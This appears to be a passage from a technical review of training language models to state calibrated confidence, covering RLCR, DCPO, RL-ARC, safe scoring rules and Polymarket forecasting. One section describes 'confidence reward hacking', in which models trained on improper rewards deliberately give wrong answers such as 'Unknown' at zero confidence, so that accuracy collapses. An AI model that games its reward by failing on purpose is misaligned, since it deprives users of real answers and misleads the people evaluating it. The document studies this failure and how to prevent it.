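Off-distribution, RLCR had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC of any method. Its average ECE of 0.21 is still large, though, and results varied widely between datasets. The last column below shows the Brier score the model would have got if it had stated its overall accuracy on each dataset as its confidence in every answer. GPQA consists of expert-written science questions, MATH-500 of competition problems and GSM8K of school word problems.

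| Test | RLCR accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

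RLCR clearly beat the constant only on TriviaQA, where accuracy happened to be close to that on HotpotQA. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could choose the right constant without first checking answers from each dataset. But it shows how much of the remaining error lies in the overall level of confidence. On CommonsenseQA, the model was wrong on only 8.7% of the questions, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of the ECE of 0.30, and the rest must be underconfidence. By the same reasoning, most of the error on SimpleQA must be overconfidence. The model's confidence was too high on very hard questions and too low on easy ones, as one would expect if it had stayed too close to the range that suited the training questions.

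The separate classifiers did even worse on new datasets. The Brier classifier had an ECE of 0.06 on SimpleQA but 0.63 on GSM8K, where the RLVR model was right 80% of the time. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR generalizes better because the model reasons about its uncertainty, because its confidence has to adjust as its answers change during training, or because the confidence can use the same internal representations as the answer. Their experiments directly test only the first explanation.

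RLCR also reduced ECE on two other models, with mixed results. On OLMo-2-7B, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09. On Qwen3-8B, ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and AUROC reached just 0.58.

### Mathematics and the supervised warm-up

After training on Big-Math, RLCR was as accurate as RLVR on mathematics and much better calibrated, but the classifiers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

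| Method | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Off-distribution accuracy | Off-distribution AUROC | Off-distribution ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RLVR with log-loss classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |
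| The same model with one extra instruction | 72.5% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 49.8% | 0.62 | 0.21 |

Damani and colleagues noticed that the RLCR model's analyses of its mathematics were generic and rarely mentioned a specific step, so they added a supervised warm-up before the reinforcement learning. The original model wrote solutions to 500 problems, and DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, wrote a critique of each solution without giving a confidence number. Qwen2.5-7B then learned to imitate the result. The warm-up raised AUROC on mathematics to 0.78, matching the classifiers, but accuracy off-distribution fell to 43.8%.

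They first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget what it knew. When they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a prompt instruction not to put numbers there for non-mathematical questions raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the loss came from a formatting habit. The change also removed some of the calibration advantage. ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, perhaps because the misplaced numbers had been easy errors to spot.

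### Does the written analysis matter?

RLCR changes the reward, and it also changes the prompt so that the model writes out its doubts before stating a confidence. Damani and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes by testing the HotpotQA models with and without this written analysis.

| Model and prompt | Tokens per response | ECE | Off-distribution ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
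| RLCR without analysis | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with analysis | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLVR without analysis | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty helped only a little, while the RLCR model stayed fairly well calibrated without the analysis and used less than half as many tokens. The comparison may overstate the value of the analysis, because the RLCR model always wrote one during training. A model trained without the analysis from the start might do better than 0.09.

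Damani and colleagues also tested whether the analysis contains useful information. They trained classifiers of three sizes to predict whether an answer was correct, using either the RLVR model's responses or the RLCR model's responses with the confidence numbers removed. The classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did better with the RLCR responses, while those with 7 billion did about equally well with either. So the analysis seems to state explicitly warning signs that a larger model can find in the solution by itself.

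The analysis can also give the wrong reason for doubt. One mathematics problem asks how many different films five friends watched, given that they had some films in common. The RLCR model without the warm-up failed to subtract two groups of shared films and answered 71 instead of 63. Its analysis pointed to a supposed ambiguity in the wording of the problem and did not mention this mistake. The model stated a confidence of 0.6.

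### Several responses to one question

If a model's stated confidence is informative, it should help in combining several responses to the same question. The usual method is a majority vote. Damani and colleagues instead weighted each vote by its stated confidence, so two responses with confidence 0.8 would outvote three with confidence 0.3. Averaged over seven datasets, this was more accurate than a plain majority vote, than picking the single most confident response, and than two methods that used the probability of the generated text instead of the stated confidence.

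Repeated sampling also shows how stable the confidence is. When the model wrote several analyses of the same finished answer, the stated confidences usually differed little, and averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly. They varied more when the model solved the question from scratch each time, which makes sense because it could then reach different answers.

Another check is to add up a model's confidence in different answers to the same question. If only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1. Damani and colleagues sampled many responses per question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. Suppose a model gives one answer an average confidence of 0.7, a second 0.5 and a third 0.3. The total is 1.5, so at least one of these numbers must be too high.

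On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's confidence totals clustered around 1. Off-distribution, they often exceeded 1 but stayed much closer to it than the RLVR model's did. The model can therefore state high confidence in one answer and, on another attempt at the same question, state high confidence in a contradictory answer. The check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but passing it would not show that the confidence was accurate, since a model could assign 0.9 to the wrong answer and 0.1 to the right one.

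### Does calibration cost accuracy?

The abstract of the conference version by Damani and colleagues states that RLCR improves calibration with "no loss in accuracy". Two other groups have since trained models with RLCR to compare it with their own methods, and both report losses in accuracy. Ma, Wen and colleagues trained three models on DeepScaler, a set of mathematics problems, for *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026). Lee and Lee followed the original design more closely in *RL-ARC* (2026). The table shows accuracy on the kind of questions used in training.

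| Experiment | Model | Training questions | RLVR | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Damani and colleagues | OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DeepScaler | 60.4% | 56.5% |
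| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | DeepScaler | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepScaler | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Big-Math | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Big-Math | 59.5% | 52.1% |

RLCR had the lower accuracy in all eleven comparisons. Most of the gaps are small, and several would not be meaningful on their own, but together they suggest that RLCR reduces accuracy, which makes "no loss" too strong a claim. None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether the loss would grow or shrink in the much larger models that leading companies develop.

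Part of the accuracy gap that Ma and colleagues found on Qwen3-8B comes from the prompt. When they also asked the RLVR model for a confidence, its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4%, less than a point above RLCR. The rest of the loss came mainly from hard tests. RLCR scored 90.2% on MATH-500, against 90.4% for RLVR, but 32.8% against 42.5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. That exam has only 30 problems, which they ran four times, so the difference is about 12 correct answers in 120. On programming tasks, RLCR scored 26.7% against 32.0% on a hard benchmark and 93.1% against 94.4% on an easy one. RLCR's weaker incentive to improve on hard questions might explain the larger losses there, but standard GRPO would undo much of that effect by rescaling the rewards within each group.

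Ma and colleagues argue that the conflict between accuracy and calibration is built into the training. They consider an overconfident model whose more confident responses are more often right. Training for accuracy makes those responses more common, which raises the model's average confidence, while training for calibration has to lower it. They prove that in this case the gradients for the two goals, which are the directions in which training would move the parameters, partly oppose each other.

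The proof has a gap that matters for RLCR. It holds accuracy fixed when it works out how the calibration error changes, but a model can also reduce overconfidence by becoming more accurate. Let c be the average confidence and t the accuracy, and measure the error as (c − t)². If accuracy may change too, the inner product of the two gradients becomes

2(c − t)[t(1 − t) − Cov],

where Cov is the covariance between a response's confidence and its being right. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so Cov can't be larger than t(1 − t). For an overconfident model, the expression is therefore never negative, and the conflict disappears. RLCR's own reward shows the same thing more simply. If a model always states 0.9, the Brier term costs it 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, so this term also favours right answers. Conflicts can still arise along the way, as in the earlier example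 of a worse answer with a more honest confidence. The measured losses are better evidence of a conflict than the proposition is.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a confidence reward only to the confidence tokens. On Qwen3-8B, DCPO improved on RLCR mainly in accuracy, which it brought back to 60.8%. Its ECE was 0.128, against 0.139 for RLCR. When Ma and colleagues combined the same two rewards into one, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258, which is good evidence that separation helps with these particular rewards.

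The confidence reward in DCPO is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, not a Brier score. The target is the average of the share of the group's responses that were right and the outcome of this response (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 70% of the group was right, the target is 0.85 for a right response and 0.35 for a wrong one. A model that couldn't tell its right responses from its wrong ones would do best to state 0.85 every time, though its chance of being right was 0.7. Ma and colleagues' theorem that separate training produces calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't apply to the reward they used.

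Damani and colleagues had tried a form of separation with the Brier score, training only the analysis and confidence of the finished RLVR model. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that an RLVR model may be a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. A fairer test of separation would train the answer and the confidence together from the start and apply the Brier reward only to the confidence tokens.

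Lee and Lee kept the single reward and added a second confidence, for the reasoning rather than the answer. When the answer is right, their method, RL-ARC, penalizes the squared difference between the two confidences. When it is wrong, RL-ARC penalizes the square of the reasoning confidence, in addition to the usual Brier penalty. On Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC reached 56.5% accuracy, recovering most of what RLCR (54.8%) had lost relative to RLVR (56.9%). It also lowered off-distribution ECE from 0.20 to 0.16, but off-distribution AUROC stayed at 0.54, so the model became less overconfident without getting better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

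The added terms also make the reward improper. If both have a weight of 1 and an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states 0.4. A bias towards understatement can look like better calibration on tests where models tend to be overconfident. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Lee and Lee got an even lower ECE of 0.15 with only the penalty for wrong answers, and with that penalty alone the expected reward is still highest when the answer confidence equals the true probability.

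### Several answers at once

In RLCR, the model gives one answer per response, which fits medical diagnosis badly when several conditions are plausible. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR so that the model lists three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier score of the three confidences. They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward on medical diagnosis, HotpotQA with evidence removed, and short programming tasks.

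On the diagnosis task, the multi-answer model found 0.77 correct diagnoses per set on average, against 0.65 for three separate responses from the single-answer model, and used about 510 tokens instead of 1,378. Its confidence in its first diagnosis was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01, but that diagnosis was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for the single-answer model. On programming, the first answer's accuracy rose from 27% to 48%, and its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37.

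Calibration got worse on HotpotQA, where the first answer had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, as if one of the answers had to be right. Because so much evidence was missing, the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so the total should usually have been far below 1. The reward penalized these excessive totals throughout training, but the model never explored lower ones enough to learn to use them.

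## Rewards that make a wrong answer pay

RLCR weights the Brier score and correctness equally. If the Brier score counted double, the best confidence to state would still be the true probability, but on hard questions the model would get a higher reward for an answer that was sure to be wrong, stated with confidence 0. Damani and colleagues raised this problem and proved that RLCR avoids it. Tan and colleagues worked out which other rewards avoid it, and trained small models with several that don't. They call the failure "confidence reward hacking". A model can learn it without planning to, because training makes every response with above-average reward more likely, and "Unknown" with confidence 0 can be such a response.

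### One hard question under five rewards

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and honestly states a confidence of 0.3. Its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so its expected reward under RLCR is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward falls to 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12. If the log score replaces the Brier term, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, or about −0.31. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0 in all three cases, which is more than the honest attempt earns in the last two.

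The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | 30% chance | 60% chance | 90% chance | Failing pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | never |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 | about 0.65 |
| Minus Brier only | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 | 1 |
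| Log score only | −0.61 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 1 |

If the reward scores only confidence and not correctness, a model can expect a higher reward for a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence than for an answer that has a 90% chance of being right and is stated with 90% confidence. Rewarding Doubt could use the log score alone only because it kept the answers fixed during training, so the model could not raise its reward by choosing wrong answers.

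### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues consider rewards that give f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. They set three conditions. Interpretability means that higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. Proper scoring means that the expected reward is highest when q equals p, the chance of being right. Best effort means that the expected reward for honest confidence rises with p, so the model never gains by making its answer worse.

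Their Theorem 1 reduces these conditions to two checks on the formulas. One concerns slopes. The expected reward is pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q), and it can peak at q = p only if its slope there is zero:

pf′(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) = 0.

This determines the ratio between the changes in the two rewards. At a confidence of 0.9, for example, a small increase in confidence must lower the reward for a wrong answer nine times as much as it raises the reward for a right one. If the rewards keep the corresponding ratio at every confidence, and f never falls as q rises, the reward is proper. Tan and colleagues show that every proper reward is also interpretable, so interpretability doesn't have to be required separately.

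The other check is that, at the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Passing it guarantees best effort. For an honest model, the expected reward rises with confidence p at the rate f(p) − g(p), the extra reward for being right at that confidence. This difference grows as confidence rises, so it is never negative if the check passes.

RLCR only just passes this check, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at confidence 0. Any weight above 1 on the Brier term fails it. With a weight of 2, for example, a right answer at confidence 0 earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Any positive weight on an unclipped log score also fails, because the reward for a right answer then falls without limit as confidence nears 0.

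*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of models that use tools, also notes the tie in RLCR and warns that it may make learning sensitive to the training data. One remedy it tests is cutting the weight on the Brier term to one third, so that a right answer gets a reward of at least 2/3 and a wrong one gets at most 0.

A reward that fails the check at low confidence can also favor wrong answers at higher confidence. With a double Brier term, f(q) − g(q) is negative only below 0.25, yet a model gets more reward by failing outright whenever its chance of being right is below 0.5. At a 40% chance, getting slightly worse and reporting it honestly would lower the model's expected reward, but giving up entirely and reporting zero confidence would raise it from −0.08 to 0.

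### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets: the large mathematics collections Big-Math and DeepMath-103K, HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. Questions in the modified version are harder when the missing paragraphs contained needed evidence. The program marked abstentions as wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers that were right.

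| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | Big-Math, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 32.3 |
| RLCR | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 31.2 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Minus Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
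| Log score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When the Brier or log score was the only reward, the model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers. It correctly answered 95.4% of the easy problems in Big-Math when trained for correctness, but at most 0.03% when trained on either score alone. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

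The double Brier term had a more selective effect on the modified HotpotQA. The model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions than one trained for correctness alone, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. The drop in percentage points was largest on medium questions, but the model trained for correctness alone had fewer right answers on the hard ones. The pattern fits the theory, which predicts that the model will give up on questions it would probably get wrong. By the end of training with the double Brier term, the model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with confidence 0.

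On DeepMath, both the double Brier term and the added log score reduced accuracy to almost zero. That is worse than the theory predicts for a fully trained model, which should keep answering any question it has a good chance of getting right. Early overconfidence may explain the difference. Under the double Brier term, a model that always states 100% confidence and is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − 2(1 − p), so giving up has a higher expected reward at that stage whenever p is below 2/3. Once the model stops trying, it produces few right answers to learn from.

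With the double Brier term, accuracy on Big-Math and the original HotpotQA stayed within a point of the correctness-only result, so an incentive to fail doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Tan and colleagues don't determine when it does. The model may first have to give up on some questions by chance during training, since it can't learn that giving up earns more reward if it never tries it.

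Average accuracy can hide losses on hard problems. With the added log score on Big-Math, accuracy fell only from 95.4% to 93.9% on easy problems, but from 32.3% to 27.5% on hard ones. Overall accuracy can even rise if a model improves on easy questions while giving up on hard ones.

Tan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on DeepMath and the modified HotpotQA, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on the modified HotpotQA. They report that the results largely agreed with the theory. Their experiments also support the earlier finding that RLCR slightly reduces accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B was less accurate when trained with RLCR than with the correctness-only reward in nine of ten comparisons across datasets and difficulty levels, mostly by about a point or less.

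### Repairing an unsafe reward

A log score is safe to combine with a correctness reward if developers both limit the range of confidence and shrink the log term. Let e be the lowest confidence the model can state and k the weight on the log score. The check at the lowest confidence then requires

1 + k ln e ≥ k ln(1 − e), or k ≤ 1/ln((1 − e)/e).

With confidence clipped to between 0.01 and 0.99, the log score's weight k can be at most about 0.22. Clipping alone is not enough, because the log score with full weight caused the collapse on DeepMath even though the lowest confidence in the experiments was 1/202. With k = 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, accuracy on DeepMath was 53.3% on easy problems and 42.6% on hard ones, slightly better than with the correctness-only reward. Tan and colleagues found no sign of deliberate failure with this reward on any dataset.

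*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) calls the same danger a "calibrated but wrong" shortcut. Its method, C3RL, gives 1 for a right answer, then adds a bonus β if the answer is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and subtracts β otherwise. With low confidence, a right answer therefore earns 1 − β and a wrong answer earns β. Keeping β at or below 0.5 would be enough to remove the incentive to answer wrongly. C3RL also adds a penalty for wrong answers to questions the original model always got right, and a bonus for right answers to questions it always got wrong. But its calibration term depends only on whether confidence is above or below a cutoff, so stating 0.9 rather than 0.7 doesn't change the reward if both are above the cutoff.

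A similar problem can arise when confidence comes from agreement between responses. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) considers a group of responses that all disagree, with only one correct. Low agreement counts as good calibration for the wrong answers and poor calibration for the right one. Training on the calibration reward alone would make the only correct answer less likely, so the method adds a reward for correctness.

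### From abstention tests to scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues proposed threshold penalties closely related to these rewards, which deduct t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. All four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 every model still had a negative average score and would have done better by abstaining on every question.

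Stating the penalty for errors can also change which model gets more questions right. Without instructions about scoring, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong because it usually abstained. When the models were told in the question that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed more and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

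Averaging such tests over all thresholds gives a full scoring rule. Suppose the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and a program then applies every threshold from 0 to 1. The answer counts at thresholds below q, and the program treats it as an abstention at the rest. If threshold t has weight w(t), the rewards for right and wrong answers are

f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt and g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) t/(1 − t) dt.

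At a single threshold t, the expected score for answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), which is positive only when t is below p. The model does best if its answer counts at every threshold below p and at none above, which means stating q = p. The reward is therefore proper. The expected total is also never negative, and failing with confidence 0 scores 0, so the model can't gain by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues credit the averaging idea to two other groups, led by Jiayun Wu and Sean Wu.

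The weight w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR reward:

f(q) = ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)²

g(q) = −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q².

For the question with a 30% chance of success, each threshold t contributes 2(0.3 − t) to the expected reward. Integrating this from t = 0 to t = 0.3 gives 0.09, as before.

Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting the weak form of their conditions is an average of this kind plus a constant that depends on whether the answer is right or wrong. The constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers. The double Brier reward violates this requirement because it is equivalent to using the weight 4(1 − t) and then deducting 1 point from every right answer.

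Some developers may want a model to abstain when its chance p of being right is low. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold t and subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. They describe t as the confidence below which abstaining is better than answering, but the actual cutoff can be higher. With this change, RLCR gives an answer with honestly stated confidence an expected reward of (p − t)², while an abstention scored as a wrong answer with confidence 0 gets t². Abstaining is then better whenever p is below 2t, so a cutoff of 0.3 requires setting t to 0.15.

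### Choosing which error costs more

Safe rewards differ in how they penalize a model for stating a confidence other than the best one. Giving every threshold equal weight produces f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. RLCR puts three quarters of its weight on thresholds below 0.5, while the hybrid puts half there. The hybrid therefore puts more weight on high thresholds, where the penalty for error is large, and penalizes overconfidence more severely.

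Tan and colleagues order safe rewards from those that penalize overconfidence lightly to those that penalize underconfidence lightly. They place a family called Overconfidence-k between the correctness-only reward and RLCR, and its weight concentrates on the lowest thresholds as k grows. They place Underconfidence-k between RLCR and the hybrid, and its weights become more equal as k grows. The table shows how much expected reward a model loses by stating a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5 when its chance of being right is 0.7.

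| Reward | Loss from stating 0.9 | Loss from stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

For every reward except the correctness-only one, the single best confidence to state is the true probability of being correct, so a perfectly trained model would be calibrated under any of them. Real models miss this optimum, and in the experiments they tended to err in the predicted direction. On Big-Math, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident after training for correctness alone and slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000, while RLCR and the hybrid both gave good calibration. The trend was similar on the other datasets and models, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

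Tan and colleagues say that accuracy was largely similar under the safe rewards and the correctness-only reward. The hybrid is a clear exception on DeepMath, where Qwen2.5-3B solved 33.1% of the easy problems and 29.2% of the hard ones, compared with 53.1% and 41.9% after training for correctness alone. The hybrid's severe penalty for overconfidence may be responsible. The experiments convert a stated 100 to a probability of about 0.995, at which a wrong answer loses 4.3 points. A model that still states 100 every time would therefore do better by giving up on any problem it has less than an 81% chance of solving, compared with about 50% under RLCR.

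## Forecasting questions settled by events

Forecasting questions, unlike trivia and mathematics questions, ask about something nobody knows yet, such as whether a football team will win next Tuesday. The label comes from what later happens. On a yes-or-no question, the model states only the probability that the event will happen. Because it doesn't choose an answer, it can't gain by giving a wrong one on purpose, so the negative Brier score is safe to use as the whole reward.

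### Noisy, late and easily leaked outcomes

A model that knew enough could be certain of every trivia answer, but even an excellent forecaster may not get beyond 70% confidence on a coming election. Training then gets only one label per event, which is whether it happened. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and two responses forecast 0.1 and 0.2. If the event doesn't happen, which is the case nine times in ten, the true forecast of 0.1 scores better by 0.03. If it does happen, 0.1 scores worse by 0.17. The average advantage of the true forecast is only 0.01, and it takes about 144 such questions before that average is twice its standard error. Some developers therefore train on market prices, which are less random than outcomes. The LessWrong post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* notes that market prices have limits and biases of their own.

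Developers also have to wait for outcomes. A question about next year's elections would delay the reward by a year, so most experiments use events that have already happened, but only after the model's original training text ends. The risk is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model before it makes its forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Information can leak through the inputs, for example when a news site updates an old article after the event and the model reads the new version, or through the training data, when the result is already in the text the model was trained on. Either kind makes a test too easy and, during training, rewards the model for spotting hints.

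Researchers need sources they can restrict by date. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gave models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters either news summaries or a tool for accessing Wikipedia revisions, which show an article as it was on a given day.

### A forecaster trained on Polymarket

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. On this prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens, and a share's price is the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. For each question, the researchers picked a random date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and put news headlines from before that date into the prompt. The model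 reasoned and then stated a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score, or −1 if the scoring program found no valid probability. Later runs added 100,000 questions that a language model had written from sources such as news articles.

Training used each question once, in time order. On further passes, the model would already have learned the outcomes, which Turtel and colleagues report leads to severe overfitting.

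The researchers took more precautions with the 1,265 test questions. Every forecast date came after the last training question had resolved. They used OpenAI's o3 model to find headlines that revealed later information, and dropped the questions it flagged. They also dropped questions whose scheduled closing date had not yet arrived. A question such as "Will X happen before the end of the year?" can resolve early only if X happens, so including early-resolved questions would have made "yes" answers too common.

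| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original 14B model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is a reinforcement learning algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward, and modified GRPO is GRPO without the division by the spread of the group's rewards. These results are from 2025, when o1 was still considered a frontier model. The trained ensemble's 0.011 lead over o1 was statistically significant at the 5% level, but modified GRPO's 0.010 lead was not. The original model was already fairly well calibrated, and the 95% confidence interval for the ensemble's ECE runs from 0.041 to 0.082, so calibration did improve, but only modestly.

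Better calibration would close only a small part of the 0.039 gap in Brier score between the ensemble and the market. If the ensemble's calibration error of 0.062 is spread evenly over its forecasts, it adds only about 0.004 to the score. The rest of the gap comes from discrimination, since the market's forecasts better separated the events that happened from those that didn't.

The model's forecasts still contained some information that the market prices lacked. Turtel and colleagues simulated each forecaster betting one share on every question at the last quoted price plus one cent. The ensemble made $52 on $433 of bets, and o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ensemble's profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. Where the market was confident, the ensemble's bets against it did no better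 than chance. Real trades might not have gone through at those prices.

### How standard GRPO breaks a proper reward

After training with standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron, the model described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered 0.000. With modified GRPO, only 7.9% of forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth. Extreme forecasts aren't always mistakes, because many markets are about unlikely events, but a forecast of exactly 0 means that the event is impossible.

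The cause is that standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. In trivia, the same group can contain right and wrong answers. In a yes-or-no forecast, all the responses in a group are about the same event and share one outcome, and the division rescales rewards by a different amount when that outcome is "yes" than when it is "no".

Take an event with a 10% chance and a group split evenly between forecasts of 0 and 0.2.

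| Outcome | Reward for 0 | Reward for 0.2 | Standard GRPO, for 0 | Standard GRPO, for 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event (90%) | 0 | −0.04 | +1 | −1 |
| Event (10%) | −1 | −0.64 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1 and a model forecasts either 0 or 0.2. The two forecasts are equally far from the true probability, so they earn the same Brier reward on average. Compared with forecasting 0.2, forecasting 0 earns 0.04 more when the event doesn't happen and 0.36 less when it does, so one loss cancels nine gains. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes each gain and loss count equally. The forecast of 0 earns the higher reward nine times in ten, so training makes it more common. Training would favor 0 over the true forecast of 0.1 for the same reason.

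Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derived the general rule for large groups. Let p(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's current forecasts would get if k happened. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, standard GRPO pulls the forecasts towards probabilities proportional to

p(k)/σ(k).

The target is correct only if σ(k) is the same for every outcome.

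For a yes-or-no event, this makes the drift easy to calculate. If the forecasts cluster closely around q, the spread of their Brier scores is proportional to 1 − q when the event happens and to q when it doesn't. The odds of the new target (the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no") are therefore

p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q).

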